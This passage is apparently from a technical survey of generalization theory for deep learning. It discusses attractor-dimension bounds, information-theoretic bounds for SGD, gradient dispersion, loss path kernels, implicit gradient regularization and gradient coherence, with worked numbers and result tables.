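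With the rates from the example, the radius shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.5) per step. The three longer axes need about e^(0.7), e^(0.6) and e^(0.4) times as many balls, or e^(1.7) in total, so the dimension is 1.7/0.5 = 3.4. Covering an ellipsoid with balls can also multiply the number of balls by a constant factor of up to 3ᵈ, which would make the estimate too large if it applied at every step. The proof treats m steps as one, so the factor applies only once every m steps and its effect becomes negligible as m grows.

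The mutual information between sample and attractor remains in the bound, and here it isn't under a square root. With the earlier lower bound of about 7,700 for CIFAR-10 networks, the third term is at least 34 for a loss that can't exceed 1. The paper also proves a version that replaces the information with random set stability:

E[G(A)] ≤ 2 · E[ B/n + Lδ + βₙ^(1/3) · ( 1 + B · √(4 · dim_S · log(1/δ)) ) ].

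### Which assumptions are doubtful

The theorem requires a step map with two continuous derivatives. The paper's MNIST networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. The gradient can jump when a unit switches on, so the step map isn't even continuous. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation, so it doesn't have this problem.

A unique, compact attractor must also exist. Some border pixels are black in every MNIST training image. If black is encoded as 0, the weights attached to those pixels don't affect the training loss. The MNIST experiments don't use weight decay, which would pull these weights towards zero, so the weights never move and no bounded set can attract every starting point. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) treats it as an open question whether gradient descent has any bounded set that it cannot leave.

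The bounded distortion assumption is probably the most restrictive. It requires volumes to grow at nearly the same long-run rate everywhere on the attractor. The chaotic example violates it because m steps stretch small differences by 4ᵐ at the fixed point w = 0 but by 2ᵐ at the fixed point w = 3/4. For full-batch gradient descent, the attractor contains every stationary point, so the assumption fails if two of them have different growth rates. The classical bound on Hausdorff dimension uses the point where volumes grow fastest and doesn't need this assumption, so a different proof might be able to drop it.

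Learning rate decay violates the theory's assumption that the update rule stays the same apart from the random choice of batch. As η goes to zero, J approaches the identity and all stretching rates approach zero.

Finite training is a problem even at a constant learning rate, because runs reach the attractor only in the limit of infinite time. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and Damian, 2024) averages out the oscillations at the edge of stability and finds that the smoothed path keeps making progress. A run that is still making progress may be far from the attractor that the theorem describes.

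### Estimating the whole spectrum

Computing the dimension requires the small curvatures as well as the largest one. Most curvatures in a trained network are close to zero, and so are their rates. Suppose the positive rates add up to 1 and the remaining directions each have a rate of −0.0001. It takes 10,000 of those directions to bring the sum back to zero, so the dimension is above 10,000. Completely flat directions have a rate of exactly 0 and each add 1 to the dimension whenever λ₁ is not negative. With 50,000 training examples, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the second term of the bound exceeds 1 once the dimension is above about 680.

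For an MNIST network with 12,960 parameters, the paper computes the full Hessian, which takes about 0.7 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The Hessian of the next network, with 278,800 parameters, would take 311 gigabytes, and that of GPT-2, with 124 million, about 61 million gigabytes. For these networks the paper uses stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which only needs products of the Hessian with a vector. One can compute such a product without storing the Hessian, by differentiating the gradient along the vector. The method works as follows:

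1. Draw a batch and a random vector of plus and minus ones.
2. Multiply the vector by the batch's Hessian repeatedly, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m steps, this gives an m × m matrix that summarizes the Hessian.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the small matrix, which approximate curvatures, and a weight for each that estimates the share of all curvatures near it.
4. Repeat with new batches and vectors, and average the results into a histogram or a smooth curve.
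5. Convert each curvature a into the rate ln|1 − ηa|, sort the rates, and apply the formula for dim_S.

The batch changes between repetitions because SGD's stability depends on the whole distribution of batch Hessians, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) notes. The estimate departs slightly from the definition because it pools the curvatures from all batches before sorting, instead of sorting the rates within each batch and then averaging across batches. If two batches have rates (0.3, −0.5) and (0.1, −0.1), averaging the sorted rates gives 0.2 and −0.3, and a dimension of 1.67. Pooling all four rates with half weight gives 1.8. Pooling never gives a lower dimension than averaging. The estimate also uses one parameter vector instead of the worst point on the attractor, which tends to lower the result.

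For GPT-2, the paper applies the same formula to SGD with momentum and to AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, although their steps have Jacobians different from the one the formula assumes. Cohen and colleagues give a stability threshold of 3.8/η for a standard form of momentum at strength 0.9. A curvature of 3/η is then stable, but under the formula it would double differences at every step. The paper lists extending the theory to adaptive optimizers as future work.

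The method saves memory, but not necessarily computing time. Storing 5,000 copies of GPT-2 takes about 2.5 terabytes, while the vectors for 100 Lanczos steps take about 50 gigabytes. The method also avoids computing distances between pairs of networks, but it requires many Hessian products, each of which takes a few times as much computation as a gradient. For the smallest network, the paper uses 500 repetitions of 100 steps, or 50,000 products. For the network with 278,800 parameters, it uses two epochs' worth of batches. At 100 products per batch, that amounts to 200 epochs of Hessian products, while the network itself trained for only 100 epochs.

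## Bounds built from gradient norms and gradient variance

Most gradient-based bounds limit the average generalization gap of one trained network using the mutual information between its parameters and the training data. Some newer bounds do not use mutual information.

### Noisy gradient descent

The starting point is a theorem that Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017. Let W now be the final parameters and I(S, W) the ordinary, rather than total, mutual information between them and the training sample S. Then

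|E[G(W)]| ≤ √( 2R² · I(S, W) / n ).

Here R is a constant, not the population risk. It bounds how much the loss varies from example to example, and equals 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1.

The proof follows the PAC-Bayesian argument for random sets, with one parameter vector in place of a trajectory. Rademacher complexity is unnecessary for a single vector because, if the vector is independent of the sample, the expected value of exp(λG) is at most exp(λ²R²/(2n)) for any λ. Switching to the trained parameters then adds a term of at most I(S, W).

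Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bounded the information for optimizers that add fresh Gaussian noise to every step, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The argument has three steps:

1. The final parameters contain no more information about the sample than the whole path does.
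2. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information in the path is the sum of what each step adds, given the parameters before it.
3. Given those parameters and the batch, the next vector is Gaussian, and its centre has moved by η times the gradient. Two Gaussians with the same σ and centres a distance r apart have a divergence of r²/(2σ²). A step with gradient norm at most L therefore adds at most η²L²/(2σ²).

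Adding up T steps gives

|E[G(W)]| ≤ √( (R²/n) · T · η²L²/σ² ).

With η = 0.01, σ = 0.01 and L = 1, each step adds at most 0.5 to the information, so the total is at most 50 after 100 steps. For 50,000 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.022 after 100 steps and 0.22 after 10,000. If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/k and the noise variance equals the learning rate, the sum grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

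The loss needn't be convex, and the bound also holds for an average of the iterates or anything else computed from them. But L must bound the gradient norm everywhere, and the choice of batch must not depend on the current parameters.

The small values in this example require noise much larger than the gradient step. In a network with 1.65 million parameters, noise of 0.01 per coordinate moves the parameters by about 12.8 at every step, while the gradient moves them by 0.01. If we reduce σ until the noise is only as long as the gradient step, the bound becomes much larger. Even in a sharper form of the bound, each step then adds up to (d/2) · log(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)), or about 570,000, and the bound on the gap is 2.4 after a single step.

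Later work made the information term smaller. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) uses the information that W contains about each training example separately. If W is the average of n Gaussian numbers, its information about all of them together is infinite, but its information about any one of them is ½ · log(n/(n − 1)), or about 0.00001 for n = 50,000. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) considers training on one example chosen at random from each of a set of pairs, and measures how much W reveals about which examples were chosen. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, so the term is always finite.

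### Noise that exists only in the proof

Adding noise to real training changes the algorithm and may make it perform worse, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) points out. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a way to analyze plain SGD instead. Their proof imagines a second path that takes the same steps as the real one, with gradients computed at the real parameters, but adds Gaussian noise after each step. The theorem of Xu and Raginsky applies to the end of this noisy path, and the proof then adds the cost of returning to the real parameters. The bound contains three quantities:

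- The gradient variance Vₖ is the expected squared distance between the batch gradient at step k and the population gradient, which is the gradient of the expected loss on new data.
- The gradient sensitivity Qₖ is the expected squared change in the population gradient when one adds the noise accumulated so far to the parameters.
- The output sensitivity F is the difference between the effects of the accumulated noise on the test loss and on the training loss at the end of training.

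The variance replaces the squared norm because training on a different sample would also push the parameters along the population gradient. Only deviations from it reveal anything about the particular sample. The sensitivity Qₖ appears because the noisy path doesn't show exactly where the real parameters were, and so leaves the gradient there uncertain. With a constant learning rate and noise level, the theorem reads

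|E[G(W)]| ≤ √( (4R²/n) · (η²/σ²) · Σₖ E[Vₖ + Qₖ] ) + F.

A larger σ reduces the factor η²/σ² but increases Qₖ and usually F. Since the noise is imaginary, one can choose σ to make the bound small without changing the training, as long as the choice does not depend on the path that training takes.

Vₖ measures the variance of batch gradients around the population gradient, rather than around the average training gradient as is usual. When a network fits its training set almost perfectly, its batch gradients are close to zero, so Vₖ is close to the squared norm of the population gradient. Estimating Vₖ requires data from outside the training set.

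For smooth losses and one pass through the data, Neu and colleagues obtain a bound of order 1/√n with batches of about √n examples and a learning rate of order 1/√n. With small batches, the learning rate must be much lower, of order 1/n, and the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/3). The constants grow with the number of parameters.

The bound also tightens with larger batches, which average out gradient noise, but in practice models trained with larger batches often generalize worse. Neu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their analysis does not explain why SGD reaches solutions that generalize well.

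### Gradient dispersion

The sensitivity Qₖ keeps growing as the imaginary noise accumulates. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed it by comparing every batch gradient with a mean gradient that doesn't depend on the current parameters. They call the expected squared distance from this mean the gradient dispersion, written Dₖ here. It is usually larger than Vₖ, but the two are close near a minimum, and both tend to fall during training. (Wang and Mao also restate the earlier bound with 8 in place of 4, which is the constant that the steps of its proof give.)

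Without Qₖ, one can solve for the best noise level. The dispersion term is proportional to 1/σ. If noise does not lower the expected loss, a quadratic approximation of the training loss puts the cost of returning to the real parameters at about σ²T/2 times the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all curvatures. Minimizing the total over σ gives

E[G(W)] ≤ (3/2) · ( (R²T/n) · η² · Σₖ E[Dₖ] · E[tr H] )^(1/3).

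With η = 0.01, a dispersion of 1, 10,000 steps and 50,000 examples, the right-hand side exceeds 1 once the trace is above about 6. By comparison, the curvature in a single direction can reach about 200 at the edge of stability for this learning rate.

Wang and Mao computed the bound for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, varying the width and the share of random labels. On a logarithmic scale, the bound followed the difference between test and training loss in all four comparisons and decreased as the networks became wider.

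They also plotted the dispersion over training. With noisy labels, it first fell while training and test accuracy rose together. It then rose to a peak as the two accuracies separated, and fell again as the network finished memorizing the labels. To test whether reducing dispersion helps, they clipped any gradient that was longer than the one K steps earlier. On MNIST, with 20% of the labels randomized in both the training and test sets, networks trained with clipping stayed at about 80% test accuracy. A classifier that predicts every true label would reach only 82%, since a random label is correct a tenth of the time. But clipping also slows training when memorization begins, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lower dispersion from that of early stopping.

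A second intervention targets the curvature term by penalizing the rise in training loss under random noise. With ten noise samples per update, it raised VGG-16's test accuracy from 72.2% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 93.7% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Using the real gradient noise

Wang and Mao (2022), in *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, replace the random error of batch gradients with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. This makes SGD itself a noisy algorithm, so they don't need imaginary noise. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 performed about the same when trained with this Gaussian noise as with SGD.

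Their sharper bound compares the variance of the per-example gradients in each coordinate j over the whole data distribution, αⱼ, with the variance over the training set, βⱼ. The bound treats the coordinates separately, and each training step adds the sum of log(αⱼ/βⱼ) over all coordinates to the information term. A step adds nothing if the two variances are equal in every coordinate.

However, small mismatches can raise the bound substantially. If the training variances are 1% too low in each of 1.65 million coordinates, one step adds about 16,600 and brings the bound to 0.29. The theorem also assumes that the noise covariance is positive definite, meaning there is some noise in every direction. This assumption fails for any network with more parameters than training examples, because n gradients vary in at most n − 1 directions around their mean.

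A simpler version of this bound adds the logarithm of the gradients' average size and subtracts the logarithms of the noise variances, so multiplying all gradients by the same number leaves it unchanged. It therefore supports gradients with evenly spread noise rather than small gradients, although Wang and Mao take it as a reason to keep gradient norms small during training.

### Shifting parameters along flat directions

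In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the 2021 dispersion bound on ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As the batch size decreased, the measured generalization gap shrank but the bound grew. The curvature term partly followed the gap, but the dispersion term increased.

Their proof therefore moves the final parameters before adding any noise. This shift may depend on everything in the run, including the data. It moves the parameters towards their average over many training runs, which contains no information about any one sample, and mostly along flat directions, where the loss hardly changes. If U is the difference between a run's total movement and the average movement, and the shift is Δ, the information part of the bound is

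√( (R²/(nσ²T)) · E‖U + Δ‖² ).

The bound is this quantity plus penalties for the shift and the noise. For each setting, Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 models on different splits of CIFAR-10. Their bound was only a few percent above the measured gap in cross-entropy, and it changed in the same direction as the gap when batch size or learning rate varied.

That closeness is largely a result of using λ = 10⁹ in the comparison across batch sizes and learning rates, where λ controls how much weight the shift gives to removing information. As λ grows, Δ approaches −U, so in the limit the shifted parameters no longer depend on the sample and their average gap is zero. The penalty for the shift is the gap before it minus the gap after it, which then equals the original gap, so the bound reduces to the statement that the gap is at most itself. The experiment mainly checks a second-order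 approximation of the gap, computed with gradients from held-out data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the information terms almost vanish and name the dependence on population gradients as the main limitation.

The theoretical gain is more substantial. For full-batch gradient descent on convex Lipschitz losses over a bounded set, earlier information bounds stay above a fixed constant on some problems, however large the number of training examples n is. The new technique recovers the 1/√n rate by comparing the trained parameters with nearby ones that carry no information about a given example.

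### What the full-batch gradient norm cannot measure

The simplest gradient measure adds up the squared norm of the full-batch gradient ḡ, the average gradient over all training examples. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, this sum contains almost no information. The parameters move at velocity −ḡ, so the training loss falls at the rate ‖ḡ‖², and

∫ ‖ḡ(t)‖² dt = R̂(w₀) − R̂(w_T).

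The integral has the same value for every run with the same initial and final training loss. A ten-class network that starts with uniform guesses has a cross-entropy of about 2.3. If its loss falls to near zero, the integral is about 2.3 whether the labels are true or random, although Zhang and colleagues found generalization gaps of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones.

For gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the sum of η‖ḡ‖² over training is close to the fall in loss. Without the factor η, the sum is close to the fall in loss divided by η, so it ranks runs with the same fall in loss only by their learning rate. At larger learning rates these approximations fail, because one step lowers the loss by about η‖ḡ‖² · (1 − ηa/2), where a is the curvature along the gradient. Near the edge of stability, the sum weighted by η can be much larger than the fall in loss,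 and the excess measures how strongly the parameters oscillate.

Other gradient measures escape the identity:

- **Path length.** A gradient of norm 1 for one unit of time and a gradient of norm 0.1 for 100 units both lower the loss by 1, but the paths have lengths 1 and 10.
- **Per-example gradients.** With two training examples in one dimension, gradients of 1 and 1 have the same average as gradients of 11 and −9. The mean squared norm is 1 in the first case and 101 in the second.
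- **Batch gradients.** The expected squared norm of a batch gradient is ‖ḡ‖² plus the variance of the batch gradients, so it includes the disagreement between examples.

### The loss path kernel

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, use this identity in a bound based on per-example gradients. For two examples z and z′, the loss path kernel adds up the inner products of their gradients along the path:

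K(z, z′) = ∫ ∇ℓ(w_t, z) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) dt.

The kernel K(z, z′) measures how much training on one example lowers the loss on the other. Under gradient flow, the final loss on any example z is exactly its initial loss minus the average of K(z, zᵢ) over the training examples zᵢ. The trained network's loss is therefore a kernel machine, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Classical results bound the Rademacher complexity of such functions.

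Those bounds require a kernel chosen before seeing the data. Chen and colleagues show that replacing one training example changes the path, and hence the kernel, only a little. Their bound on the gap holds with probability at least 1 − ζ:

G(w_T) ≤ Γ + ε + 3 · √( log(4n/ζ) / (2n) ),

Γ = (2/n) · √(R̂(w₀) − R̂(w_T)) · √( Σᵢ ∫ ‖∇ℓ(w_t, zᵢ)‖² dt ).

The first square root in Γ comes from the gradient-flow identity and is the same for all runs with the same initial and final loss. Differences in Γ between such runs come from the per-example norms. If the per-example gradients were 11 and −9 throughout training instead of 1 and 1, Γ would be ten times as large.

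The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1 that is Lipschitz and smooth in the parameters. For non-convex losses and long training, the error ε is of order √(T/n), where T is the training time, so it doesn't shrink with more data if T grows in proportion to n. The last term is 12 percentage points for 4,000 examples and 95% confidence.

Chen and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent to train a two-layer network with 400 hidden units to distinguish cats from dogs on 4,000 CIFAR-10 examples. Γ rose and then levelled off, much like the generalization gap, and both increased with the share of random labels. An older bound based on weight norms gave 12,557 for the same network. A version of Γ for batches also followed the gap during SGD training of ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10.

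Chen and colleagues also discuss bounds that use the norm of the full training gradient. Li and colleagues derived one of these for Langevin dynamics by combining PAC-Bayesian theory with stability. Like the Langevin bound for random sets, it fails without added noise.

### The contribution of each step

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, reached nearly the same measure from a different direction. They write the final gap as the initial gap, which is zero on average, plus the change at each step. For small learning rates, this change is approximately the step multiplied by the difference between the population gradient and the training gradient. Their measure of the trajectory's complexity is

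C = (2/√n) · Σₖ (fall in training loss at step k) · rₖ.

The factor rₖ is the root mean square of the per-example gradient norms, divided by ‖ḡ‖. It is 1 when all examples have the same gradient and large when their gradients mostly cancel. For 50,000 examples and a fall in loss of 2.3, C is 0.02 if rₖ is always 1 and 0.21 if it is always 10. Reducing the loss therefore adds little to C while the examples have similar gradients, and much more late in training, when their gradients point in different directions.

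By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C is never larger than Γ under gradient flow, and the two are equal if rₖ is constant. Agreement between them in experiments is therefore not independent evidence.

The theorem of Fu and colleagues bounds the average gap by C times two other factors, plus an error on the order of the learning rate. The first factor is large if the norm of the population gradient is ever much larger than that of the training gradient. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the ratio of the two norms stayed near 1 early in training but rose once the training loss became small.

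The second factor is the ratio of ‖ḡ‖ to the norm of the same average after each example's gradient is given a random sign. Random signs make the gradients cancel, so this factor is at least √n/rₖ at every step, although Fu and colleagues treat it as independent of n. The √n offsets the 1/√n in C, and the complete bound is at least about twice the total fall in training loss for any n. The generalization gap is smaller than this for any network whose test loss did not rise during training.

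On a toy problem with a linear model and 100 training examples, the complete bound was 3.62 and the actual gap was 1.49. Two stability bounds gave 4.04 and 4,417. For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues plotted C without the bound's other factors. After an early phase of training, C rose along with the gap. It also rose with the share of random labels. When they raised the learning rate within a range of low values, both C and the gap fell. These results support C as an empirical measure, but its theorem adds little.

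### A differential equation for the gap

The information bounds add up gradient variance over the whole run and never subtract anything. Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, derived an equation in which the effect of earlier variance can fade. Imagine training one network on all n examples and n more networks that each leave out one example. For each example, compare the loss of the network that did not train on it with the loss of the one that did. The average difference, A(t), approximates the expected generalization gap under mild conditions. Under gradient flow it satisfies

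dA/dt = −c(t) · A + tr Σ(t) / (n − 1),

where Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients and its trace is their total variance.

The last term is the perturbation factor, which makes the networks diverge. Leaving out example i changes the average gradient by (gᵢ − ḡ)/(n − 1), up to sign, where gᵢ is that example's gradient. Taking the dot product of this change with gᵢ and averaging over the examples gives the total variance divided by n − 1. The contraction factor c(t) measures how strongly training on the shared examples shrinks the gap between the losses.

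If both factors are constant, the gap levels off at their ratio. With a total variance of 100 and 50,001 examples, the perturbation factor is 0.002. If c is 0.01, the gap approaches 0.2. Without contraction, it would reach 2 after 1,000 units of time and keep growing.

Generalization bounds can shrink much more slowly than the gap they bound. Suppose each of n training examples is one of two fixed points with equal probability. A generalization gap arises only if the sample misses one of the points, which happens with probability 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. Yang and Chaudhari's equation gives this exponential rate, while information bounds give 1/n and weight-norm bounds give 1/√n.

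The table shows some of their estimates of the cross-entropy on test data. The first and the last three rows use two-class versions of the datasets.

| Network and dataset | Training examples | Estimated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 50,000 | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1,100 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Fully connected with SGD, MNIST | 1,100 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR | 2,000 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
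| Wide residual network, CIFAR | 2,000 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR | 2,000 | 0.529 | 0.546 |

They also express the gap in terms of the network's errors at the start of training and a matrix computed from the path. The matrix has small eigenvalues for patterns of error that training can correct without creating much of a gap. On a two-class MNIST task, the 5% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues contained 87% of the initial error, and the final gap was 0.118. With random labels, the corresponding 5% contained 8% of the initial error, and the gap was 1.372.

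These estimates are accurate, but they require retraining. To compute the contraction factor, Yang and Chaudhari trained on 100 reduced datasets, each missing 10 or 100 examples. Those runs give A(t) directly, as in cross-validation, and the formula for c(t) divides by A(t). The close agreement therefore confirms the equation and its numerical solution, but it doesn't show that gradient variance from a single run is enough to predict the gap.

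## Gradient norms and gradient alignment as signals during training

Gradients recorded during training can also be useful without a bound. Researchers use them to rank finished networks, to decide when to stop a run, and to change the training itself, such as by penalizing large gradients. A signal that works for one of these uses may not work for the others. Suppose a signal takes the values 1, 3 and 2 at three checkpoints of one run and 101, 103 and 102 in another, and test accuracy peaks at the middle checkpoint in both. The signal is highest at the best checkpoint in each run, but it may not show which run is better. A penalty on gradient norms can improve training even if gradient norms don't predict generalization in networks trained without the penalty, because the penalty alters every update.

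### The penalty implied by finite steps

One reason to expect gradient norms to matter comes from the size of the steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent with learning rate η approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss,

R̂(w) + (η/4) · ‖ḡ(w)‖²,

where ḡ is the full-batch gradient. The derivation compares one step with gradient flow over the same time η:

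1. Gradient flow moves at velocity −ḡ, but ḡ changes along the way. After time η, it has moved by −ηḡ + (η²/2) · Hḡ, up to terms of order η³, where H is the Hessian.
2. A gradient descent step moves by −ηḡ, without the second term.
3. To make the flow match the step, add −(η/2) · Hḡ to its velocity. Over time η, this cancels the second term.
4. The gradient of ‖ḡ‖² is 2Hḡ, so the added velocity is the downhill direction of (η/4) · ‖ḡ‖².

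For a loss with one parameter and curvature a, if ηa = 0.2, one step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.8. Gradient flow multiplies it by 0.819 on the original loss and by 0.803 on the modified one. The approximation fails at the edge of stability, where ηa = 2, because the step multiplies the displacement by −1 while the modified flow multiplies it by about 0.02.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to SGD that uses every example once per epoch. They average over all orders of the batches. To second order, gradient flow over an epoch contains an interaction term for every pair of batches, including each batch with itself. SGD has no self-interaction terms because it uses each batch only once, and their absence acts as a penalty on the batch gradients gₖ. The modified loss is

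R̂(w) + (η/4) · (average of ‖gₖ‖² over the batches).

For batches much smaller than the training set, the average is about ‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ / b, where b is the batch size and tr Σ is the total variance of the per-example gradients. When the variance term dominates, the penalty's strength depends on η/b. This fits the common observation that test accuracy stays similar when learning rate and batch size change in proportion.

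The result describes an average over many possible runs, and it requires the learning rate η times the number of batches per epoch to be small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. In their main experiment, the best learning rate was 2⁻⁶ and there were about 1,560 batches per epoch, which gives a product of 24, so the expansion is accurate only for curvatures well below 0.04. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) avoids this condition by analyzing one update at a time. In that analysis, each update penalizes the gradient norm of its own batch. The derivation doesn't apply to Adam or RMSProp, which *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) analyzes separately.

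Barrett and Dherin trained fully connected networks on MNIST with different widths and learning rates. Larger learning rates and larger networks were associated with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. These results do not make the gradient norm a usable predictor, because they measured it at the iteration with the highest test accuracy, which can be found only with test data. They also divided the squared norm by the number of parameters, which by itself tends to make the measure smaller for larger networks.

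Adding the penalty explicitly gives stronger evidence. In an initial demonstration by Barrett and Dherin, it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%. Smith and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs. Without a penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy, but a penalty of strength 2⁻⁶ made the two equal. At a small learning rate, 2⁻⁶ was also the best penalty strength, and it matched the best learning rate without a penalty, as the theory predicts.

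They also tried taking several smaller steps on each batch before moving to the next, which weakens the implied penalty. With 16 steps per batch, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%.

None of this implies that a finished network with small gradients generalizes well, because gradients also become small when a network memorizes random labels.

### Penalizing micro-batch gradients

In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022), Novack, Kaur and colleagues tested whether small gradient norms explain why small batches often give higher test accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on four image datasets, with batches of 128 and of 5,120 examples. They then repeated the large-batch training with a penalty that splits each batch into 40 micro-batches of 128 examples and adds the average squared norm of their gradients to the loss. A variant, the Fisher trace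 penalty, computes these norms with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. They tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Batches of 5,120 | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| 5,120 with gradient norm penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
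| 5,120 with Fisher trace penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |

Both penalties recovered most or all of the accuracy lost with large batches. Two other penalties, on how strongly the network's outputs depend on its parameters, weighted the classes equally or randomly. These reached only 65.95% and 66.41% on CIFAR-100, no better than large batches alone, so the weighting that comes from the loss seems to matter.

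Novack and colleagues also tracked the micro-batch gradient norm during training. In networks that generalized poorly, it rose sharply early on and then fell far below its level in small-batch training. Both successful penalties prevented the early peak. A smaller norm therefore went with better generalization early in training but with worse generalization later. They describe a strong correlation between test accuracy and similarity to the small-batch curve, but they support it with plots of a few training methods, not a correlation coefficient computed over many networks.

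The effect of the gradient norm penalty depends on micro-batch size. With micro-batches of 2,560 examples, accuracy with the penalty was 64.23% on CIFAR-100, lower than without it, and 31.96% on Tiny-ImageNet. This may be because, by Smith and colleagues' formula, the variance part of the penalty is 20 times smaller for micro-batches of 2,560 than for those of 128.

Novack and colleagues tested whether a network must reproduce the small-batch gradient norms to generalize well. They changed the length of each large-batch step without adding a penalty. Iterative grafting keeps the direction of the large-batch gradient but takes the step length from one of the current micro-batch gradients. External grafting takes the length from a separate small-batch run instead. Normalized gradient descent gives every step the same length.

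| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | Iterative grafting | External grafting | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.33 | 89.99 | 92.16 | 92.12 | 92.10 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 89.56 | 86.97 | 89.06 | 88.65 | 89.39 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.21 | 66.17 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 66.83 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 64.26 | 55.94 | 63.48 | 59.71 | 58.05 |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods came close to small-batch accuracy with ResNet-18, even though the networks' micro-batch gradient norms did not follow the small-batch curve. Matching that curve is therefore not necessary for good generalization. On CIFAR-100, the methods mostly fell well short of small-batch accuracy, but iterative grafting closed about 90% of the difference for VGG-16. Novack and colleagues conclude that researchers should not base such claims on CIFAR-10 alone.

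### Agreement between gradients

Other measures compare the gradients of different examples. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that networks generalize when the gradients of many examples point in the same direction. Removing one example then barely changes the update, so training is stable. If the gradients point in different directions, the network fits each example separately, which amounts to memorizing.

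Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measure this agreement by the coherence

α = ‖ḡ‖² / (average of ‖gᵢ‖² over the examples),

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i. It equals 1/rₖ², where rₖ is the factor in the trajectory measure of Fu and colleagues. With m examples, α is 1 if all gradients are identical and 1/m if they are perpendicular and equally long. The product mα is roughly the number of examples, including itself, that a step on one example helps. For example, suppose each of four gradients has one component of 1 that all of them share and another component of 1 that is its own. Then ‖ḡ‖² is 1.25 and the average squared norm is 2, so α is 0.625 and each example helps 2.5 examples.

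In one experiment, ResNet-50 fitted both ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a version with noise in place of the images. Coherence, a measure of gradient alignment, was much higher on the real images. AlexNet's peak coherence did not show this pattern. In 2020, Chatterjee and Zielinski called the connection between alignment and generalization "complicated", as *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) notes. Coherence also falls to zero when the average gradient vanishes at the end of training, so finished networks have to be ranked by their coherence at an earlier point in training.

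Chatterjee tested the idea by modifying SGD to clip the most extreme per-example gradients in a batch for each parameter, so that a few examples cannot dominate the update. On MNIST with partly randomized labels, clipping the two highest and two lowest of every 100 values kept training accuracy from exceeding the share of correct labels, and stronger clipping slowed overfitting further. This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that measured coherence can rank networks by how well they generalize.

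Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, use gradient disparity, the distance ‖g₁ − g₂‖ between the gradients of two batches. For independent batches of size b, its expected square is 2 · tr Σ / b, where Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients, so it is closely related to gradient variance. They average it over pairs from five batches, after rescaling the losses to account for gradients shrinking during training. One version of their rule stops training once the disparity has risen in five epochs, consecutive or not.

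On 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, this rule gave VGG-13 a test accuracy of 36.96%, compared with 35.98% for five-fold cross-validation, which trains each network on only 80% of the data. In two further settings, with half the labels randomized, the baseline used ten-fold cross-validation to choose a stopping time and then retrained on all the data. On MNIST, accuracy was nearly equal, at 97.32% for disparity and 97.31% for cross-validation. On 1,280 CIFAR-100 images, disparity reached 3.68% and cross-validation 1.68%, but both networks had barely learned the task, since chance accuracy is 1%.

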